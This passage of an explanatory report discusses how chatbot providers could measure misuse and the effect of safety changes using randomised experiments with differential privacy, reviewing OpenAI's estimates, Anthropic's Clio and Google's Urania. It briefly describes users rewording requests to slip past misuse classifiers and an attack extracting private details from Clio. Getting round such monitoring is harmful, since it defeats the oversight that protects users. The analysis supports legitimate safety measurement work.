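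Invented chats may not resemble real ones. Cheu and colleagues, whose analysts at Google also cannot see the private data, warn that finding or generating suitable substitute data "has its own host of challenges." A classifier's performance can also vary greatly from one data set to another. Schirmer and colleagues' monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs when they used a classifier trained for that task and data set. With Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, they caught fewer than 80% of the harmful outputs in conversations where testers had tried to make a chatbot misbehave. A provider would overestimate its classifier's performance if it tested only on easy synthetic chats, and might underestimate it if it tested only on difficult ones.

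A third option is to run a second, more capable model inside the TEE to relabel the same requests. The TEE would release only noisy counts of how often the two models agreed in each arm. The second model could check far more users than human reviewers could, perhaps enough to detect a shift of 0.03 points. If it read only the users' messages, a pattern of disagreement in just one arm would suggest that the chatbot's replies had influenced the first classifier.

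Agreement between two models doesn't prove that either is right, because both may make the same mistake. In Crayton, two language models agreed on 94 of the 96 responses they both labeled from the balanced sample, but Crayton treats neither model's labels as the truth. On one of the matched comparisons, their labels gave estimated effects of 7.0 and 10.7 points. The extra counts would also use part of the privacy budget.

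### Before-and-after comparisons

Even with a perfect classifier, the provider could misjudge what caused a fall. An attempt to reduce harmful searches on Pornhub shows how much the answer can depend on the comparison. From February 2021, the site showed a warning to UK users who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot that referred people to an anonymous counselling service. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) studied the results in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*.

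In July 2021, before the chatbot's launch, 0.101% of searches triggered the warning. The share fell to 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, and rose to 0.088% in July 2023, when it was switched off for most of the month. The chatbot seems to have reduced these searches by 20% compared with July 2021, but by only 8% compared with July 2023. Pornhub had also changed the wording of the warning twice shortly before the chatbot was switched off.

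The evaluation can't isolate the warning's effect because the data began only after the warning launched. Scanlan and colleagues conclude that the project contributed to the fall but acknowledge that other factors may have too. A before-and-after comparison can overstate or understate an effect, depending on what else changed, whereas random assignment avoids this error.

### People with several accounts

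Random assignment works less well if one person has accounts in both arms. Suppose a safety change stops nobody, but 100 harmful requesters in the treatment arm switch to spare accounts in the control arm. The treatment count falls from 1,500 to 1,400, and the control count rises from 1,500 to 1,600. When the provider compares the two arms, it measures a fall of 12.5%, although the number of people misusing the chatbot hasn't changed.

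The experiment can also understate the effect. If someone has one account in each group, a warning on one may persuade them to stop making harmful requests on both, which lowers the control count too. Lin and Misra (2020), in *The Identity Fragmentation Bias*, analysed this problem for advertising, where companies often mistake one customer's devices for several customers. If everyone has the same number of devices and each device is equally likely to show the advertisement, the measured effect is the true effect divided by the number of devices, so analysts can correct it by multiplying by that number. But if people switch between devices in response to the advertisement, the error can go in either direction, even in a randomised experiment.

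The best remedy is to assign people rather than accounts, for instance by putting all accounts with the same phone number in the same arm. This requires more identifying information, and Lin and Misra warn that matching only some of the records can make the bias harder to predict. They propose comparing groups of similar people instead, which avoids matching individuals but gives less precise results. A chatbot provider could assign whole workplaces or regions to an arm, with a similar loss of precision.

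### Rewording requests and moving elsewhere

Some users will respond to a new safeguard by rewording their requests. If the classifier misses the new wording, its sensitivity falls in the treatment arm and the provider overestimates the improvement. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 72% would look the same as the running example's 20% fall. But if users who get a refusal try many more times, the classifier has more chances to catch them, and the provider may underestimate the improvement. Running the experiment for several weeks gives these habits time to appear, and a second model that reads whole conversations may recognise requests the classifier misses.

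Users may also take their requests to another service. The measured fall can then be correct for the provider's own chatbot but larger than the overall fall in misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users may switch AI models between stages of their work.

Better evidence comes from adult websites, several of which blocked visitors from US states that had introduced age-verification laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, by Brown, Davis and Pope, tracked individual people's browsing. Of every 100 hours people had spent on top adult sites, 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, 30 continued through VPNs, which hide a user's location, 10 moved to sites without restrictions, and 10 stopped. If the blocked sites had counted only visitors they could identify as coming from those states, they would have measured a fall of 50 hours,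 five times the real reduction.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* found that searches for the main site that complied with the laws fell by 51% within three months, while searches for a site that didn't comply rose by 48%. The percentages have different baselines, so they don't cancel out, and the study concludes that overall consumption probably fell. By contrast, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that activity didn't slow overall after a new US law and the closure of a major deepfake site, but moved mainly to other sites.

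Blocking a website is a much stronger intervention than refusing some requests, so these figures don't predict how many chatbot users would switch to another service. A single provider can't measure this displacement with its own data, however well it designs the experiment. Several providers would have to measure misuse together, or volunteers would have to share their activity across services, although serious misusers would be unlikely to volunteer.

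### Users who leave or do not opt in

A safety change may also drive away ordinary users. Suppose 100,000 harmless users in the treatment arm stop using the chatbot. If the provider divides the 1,200 harmful requesters by the 900,000 remaining users, the rate is 0.133% and the fall appears to be 11% instead of 20%. If harmful requesters leave, the rate falls, but they may be misusing another service.

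The provider should divide by the number of people it originally assigned to the arm. A person who left made no harmful requests on the service and counts as a 0. But if a device is still in use and fails to report, its user's outcome is unknown. If such failures are more common in one arm, the estimate can be too high or too low. The provider can check for this by comparing how many active accounts in each arm failed to report.

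Measuring only users who opt in can also distort the result. Suppose half of all users opt in, but only a fifth of harmful requesters do. The provider would then count 300 harmful requesters among 500,000 control users and 240 among 500,000 treatment users. The measured rate would fall by 0.012 percentage points instead of 0.030, with a margin of error of 0.009. The percentage fall would still be 20%, the same as among all users, if harmful requesters who opt in respond to the safeguard like those who don't. If they are easier to deter, the provider will overestimate the percentage fall among all users.

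The error is worse if the safety change affects who opts in. A warning might lead some misusers to turn off data sharing. If their opt-in rate fell from 20% to 16% in the treatment arm, the count would drop from 300 to 240 even if the amount of misuse stayed the same. To guard against this, the provider should record who has opted in before it assigns the arms, then compare how many people in each arm withdraw.

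Reweighting can help if the provider knows how the missing people differ from those measured. In the HIV survey, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants refused the test. They were younger and more educated on average, and more likely to report exchanging sex for cash. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested participants who resembled them, which raised the corrected estimate from 2.4% to 2.5%. A chatbot provider has less useful data, because the most important difference may be an intention to misuse the chatbot, which account records don't show. Including everyone by default, with strong privacy protection and a right to opt out, would probably leave fewer people out of the measurement.

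### False reports

Some users may send false reports, which can push the estimate in either direction. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proved that local privacy magnifies their influence for a broad class of methods. If $m$ of $n$ users lie about their data, they can shift the average by about $m/n$ without local privacy and by about $m/(\varepsilon n)$ with it, because the provider has to scale up each report to undo the noise. With randomised response, changing one report shifts the estimated count by about 2.2 people at $\varepsilon=1$ and by about 20 at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

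Secure aggregation with validity checks limits each report's influence to that of one person, but the checks can't verify that a permitted value is true. Running the classifier on the server, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), gives stronger protection because users no longer choose their own labels. They can still send misleading text, but if it affects both arms equally, most of the error cancels in the difference between them.

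## How do providers measure this now, and what would the private method add?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published measurements of how people use their chatbots. OpenAI's measurements come closest to testing a safety change, Anthropic's system is good at finding misuse that nobody predicted, and Google's system has a mathematical privacy guarantee. None of this work compares randomly assigned groups of users under differential privacy.

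### OpenAI's estimates from live traffic

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the results of a model update meant to help ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. OpenAI estimated how many users have sensitive conversations each week, and how much less often the updated model gave undesired answers (those that did not fully follow OpenAI's guidelines) than the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August.

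| Area | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired answers |
|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 0.07% (possible psychosis or mania) | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% (possible heightened attachment) | about 80% |

These small percentages represent many people. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. At 900 million users, 0.15% is 1.35 million people.

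The falls are in ChatGPT's undesired answers, not in users' requests. OpenAI gave only one estimate of the share of users in each area, so readers can't tell whether that share was rising or falling. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler criticised the lack of historical comparisons and called for regular reports, perhaps quarterly.

OpenAI gives no confidence intervals, no sample sizes for the live traffic and no differential privacy guarantee. The missing sample sizes matter because the uncertainty in the result depends heavily on them. If OpenAI had checked 200 answers from each version and found 40 undesired ones before the update and 14 after it, the fall would be 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 80%. With 2,000 answers from each version and the same rates, the interval would run from 58% to 71%.

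It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new model. OpenAI mentions no randomised control group, and it had expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. It attributes the 65% fall for self-harm and suicide to the improved model and "additional safeguards" together.

OpenAI warns that measuring rare events means trading off precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) against recall (sensitivity). To get useful recall, it has to accept some false positives.

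OpenAI says its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because it keeps revising its definitions and tools. This is a serious problem for any before-and-after comparison, since a new classifier can change the measured rate even if users and answers stay the same.

Experts sometimes disagree about which answers are undesirable. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 answers, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from a newer model than from GPT-4o, so these figures have a different baseline from those in the table.

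Tests on selected conversations can't replace live measurements either. On one set of difficult mental health conversations, the share of undesired answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The reduction in live traffic was 65%. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports results from tests on conversations that imitated high-risk situations. Safe answers improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates.

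In October 2026 OpenAI announced a Community Safety Report and said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This number is hard to interpret as a measure of safety because it could rise if more users plan violence, if OpenAI gets better at detecting them, or if it lowers its threshold for contacting the police.

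### Clio, a system for finding patterns

OpenAI had to decide which problems to measure, whereas Anthropic built Clio to find problems that nobody has thought to look for. Clio summarises large numbers of conversations without a person reading them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*).

In Clio, a language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private information. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers, and groups them into clusters. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private details. Analysts see the descriptions and the cluster sizes.

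Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio reconstructed the topic categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a provider can afford to do it often.

Clio is particularly useful when misuse is visible only across many accounts. In one case, it found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators found that automated accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed the accounts. A classifier that checked each request separately would have counted no harmful requests.

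For safety work like this, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. If a cluster looks suspicious in a safety investigation, a few authorised employees can read the conversations behind it, although Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that the system gives employees no access to raw conversations.

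Clio can also show where a harm classifier makes mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score conversations for how concerning they were, then looked for clusters where the scores disagreed with Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. In a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, they flagged only 31% of conversations. This method treats the Claude model's scores as correct, so it can miss errors that both systems make.

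### Why cluster sizes make poor statistics

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only combined results. Anthropic found that badly worded questions could put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. The researchers tried their questions on public chats first, but some that worked there failed on real Claude conversations.

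Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises against using the clusters to make strong claims about how common a harm is. Running the system twice on the same data produces different clusters. A model asked to find a problem in every conversation will usually find one, and may label a correct answer "overconfidence" for lacking caveats. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using the clusters to understand what each category contains. A yes-or-no harm classifier does this kind of sorting.

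Of the three studies, METR's comes closest to evaluating a change. Its sample covered the weeks around the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare use before and after. But METR was studying how much time Claude saves programmers, not misuse, and the sample included only users who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

Clio is also weak at detecting rare behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues say that it can't identify one isolated example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. They also say it can't prove that a type of misuse is absent. If a cluster of harmful requests disappears after a safety change, the requests may have stopped, or Clio may have put them in other clusters.

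### Private details in the summaries

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues say differential privacy is hard to apply to detailed written descriptions, so they rely on several imperfect protections and test the results. In an analysis of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how easily a less careful system could leak personal details. The test used 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics, about 60% of which contained "canaries", invented details such as email addresses and phone numbers. Software grouped the conversations and summarised each group by quoting examples from it. A canary counted as leaked if it appeared word for word in a summary.

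| | No protection | Minimum cluster size and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Published clusters | 54 | 32 |
| Clusters containing canaries | 52 | 32 |
| Clusters that leaked a canary | 50 (96.2%) | 0 |
| Canaries leaked | 51 of 1,835 (2.8%) | 0 of 1,699 |

The summaries quoted few conversations, so most canaries stayed hidden, but nearly every summary that could have leaked a canary did leak one. Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and removed text that looked like an email address, phone number or US postcode. These changes stopped every leak but eliminated 41% of the clusters.

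The 96.2% figure does not apply to Clio, which tells its models to leave out private information rather than quote users. The zero is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Mehta's redaction software searched for the canaries' own patterns. It would miss a description such as "the developer from Palo Alto" who announced a startup on a particular day. And since the minimum of 25 applies to conversations, one person could account for all of them. Clio avoids this by also requiring a minimum number of accounts.

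Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published clusters. They failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could extract private medical details from artificial chats processed by a local copy of Clio, despite its several layers of protection. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned how feasible such attacks would be. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the Imperial audit assumed too weak an attacker and that only formal privacy protection would be enough.

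Readers can sometimes work out a figure that a provider withholds. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Even if Anthropic withholds the figure for high frustration, readers can work out that it applies to the one remaining conversation. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group. Differential privacy would add noise to every count, so readers couldn't be sure that conversation existed.

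### Urania's formal guarantee

*URANIA*, by Google researchers (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), describes a way to produce summaries like Clio's with a privacy guarantee that doesn't depend on a language model following instructions. The method adds noise before any model writes a summary.

Urania first groups similar conversations, adding noise as it chooses the centre of each cluster. It then adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips any cluster whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a prepared list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most common keywords to the model that writes the summary. That model never receives the conversations, so it can't reveal anything beyond what the noisy keywords contain.

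Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified, non-private version of Clio on a public collection of chats. The topic score in the table measures how many of the non-private system's topics Urania also found, where 1 is a perfect match. The total ε is the sum of the amounts used to choose cluster centres, count cluster sizes, count keywords and prepare the keyword list.

| Setting in the paper | Total ε | Topic score |
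|---|---|---|
| No privacy | none | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 |

At the strongest setting, Urania lost most of the topics, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Yet ε = 5 is a weak guarantee for someone already under suspicion. Liu and colleagues couldn't determine which kinds of conversation disappeared first, a serious gap for anyone looking for unusual misuse. Noise can also make an empty cluster look large enough to keep. Urania then gives it random keywords, so a summary may describe a topic that nobody discussed.

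Language models asked to compare the two systems' summaries chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But both systems scored poorly when a model graded the summaries separately, averaging less than 1.4 out of 5.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports an attack designed to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private system, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores show only that the attack worked poorly on both systems, so the mathematical proof is much better evidence that Urania protects privacy.

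That proof covers single conversations, so the guarantee is weaker for anyone who has several in the data. Liu and colleagues left protecting whole users as an open problem. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) proposes a solution called DP-SPIN, which combines each user's conversations and caps their total influence before adding noise.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations with Nano Banana, its tool for generating and editing images. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a model also answered multiple-choice questions about each conversation, and Google released the answers as differentially private counts. This is close to what a safety experiment would need, and Google could adapt the questions in the same way as those in its Recorder system. But the study describes how people use the tool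 and does not test a safety change.

### What a private two-arm count would add

The following table compares these systems with the randomised experiment, in which the provider publishes one noisy count for each arm.

| Method | Formal privacy guarantee | Can find unforeseen harms | Can identify a dangerous account | Can estimate a safety change's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's live estimates | None stated | Only within chosen areas | Not from the published totals | Yes, but other changes may affect the result |
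| Clio for research | None | Yes, if the pattern is common enough | No | Poorly from clusters, better from fixed categories |
| Clio for safety | None | Yes | Yes | Poorly, for the same reasons |
| Urania | For each conversation | Common patterns only | No | Poorly from clusters, better from multiple-choice counts |
| Private two-arm count | For each user, if the provider chooses that privacy unit | No | No | Yes, with a confidence interval |

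Random assignment would remove doubts about what else had changed, so the experiment could answer OpenAI's question about undesired answers. Suppose each arm has a million users, and 200 people in the control arm receive at least one undesired answer in a week, compared with 70 in the treatment arm. At ε = 1, the 95% confidence interval for the percentage fall in affected users would run from 54% to 73%. Without privacy noise, the interval would be the same to the nearest percentage point.

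The experiment can also follow the same people for several weeks, which is harder to do safely with Anthropic's approach. Each of Anthropic's outside studies uses a new random sample, which makes it difficult to identify someone by combining results. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the risks if it supported longer studies. With differential privacy, the provider can calculate how much each extra week weakens the privacy guarantee.

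A count can measure only what the provider has decided to look for. OpenAI missed how many people were having disturbing conversations with ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Its investigators were searching for problems such as fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, not for self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI could have had a perfectly accurate private count of fraud requests and still learned nothing about those users.

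A provider therefore needs to look for new kinds of harm as well as count known ones. OpenAI now uses AI judges to look for bad model behaviour across millions of conversations, including problems that users didn't appear to notice. Once a system like this or Clio has found a new kind of harm, the provider can define it, train a classifier to detect it and run an experiment to test whether a safeguard reduces it. The privacy of the search would still depend on the system used.

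### The case for keeping access to individual chats

A provider can't use a noisy count or Urania to identify which account belongs to someone planning an attack. OpenAI says it revokes access when it detects that a person may be using its tools to plan or carry out violence. It can't refer someone to the police without knowing which account is theirs. It also notifies parents about safety concerns involving their teenage children. In February 2026 it was planning to let adult users choose a trusted person for it to notify if the user seemed to need support.

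Some safeguards need a record of what a particular user wrote earlier. OpenAI's "safety summaries" are short, model-written notes about past warning signs, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time. They help ChatGPT recognise when an apparently harmless question is part of something dangerous. If OpenAI kept labels only as totals across users, ChatGPT couldn't tell which users needed a different response.

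Human review can also protect users from mistakes. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically based on Clio's clusters, because a suspicious cluster may include innocent people. An employee who reads the conversation may see that a supposed threat was a line from a novel.

### The case for limiting access

Mehta warns that users who have done nothing wrong may avoid asking for help with mental health crises, domestic violence or immigration problems if they fear their questions will appear in published summaries, even anonymously. Knowing that an employee might read the full conversation could discourage them even more. When Tamkin and colleagues consulted civil society groups about Clio, one concern was that governments might seek access to the data.

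Reading chats is also hard on the reviewers. A former member of OpenAI's review team felt as if she read people's diaries for a living, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. The team was tiny and couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to check. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that automated alerts had also failed to reach parents as intended.

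These failures might justify hiring more reviewers and improving the alerts, or they might show that broad access to private conversations prevents less harm than providers suggest. To decide between these views, outsiders would need to know how often reviewers prevent serious harm and how many innocent people's chats they read. Outsiders can't work out either figure from OpenAI's total of 200 referrals.

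The need to stop dangerous users is a reason to let authorised staff open some flagged chats, but it does not justify letting analysts read a random sample whenever they want to evaluate a new safeguard. It also does not justify the access given to the contractors in Cox's report, who were rating ChatGPT's answers. A provider could allow human review only for credible threats and legal duties, use private counts to evaluate its safety changes, and check its classifier on invented or volunteered chats where possible.
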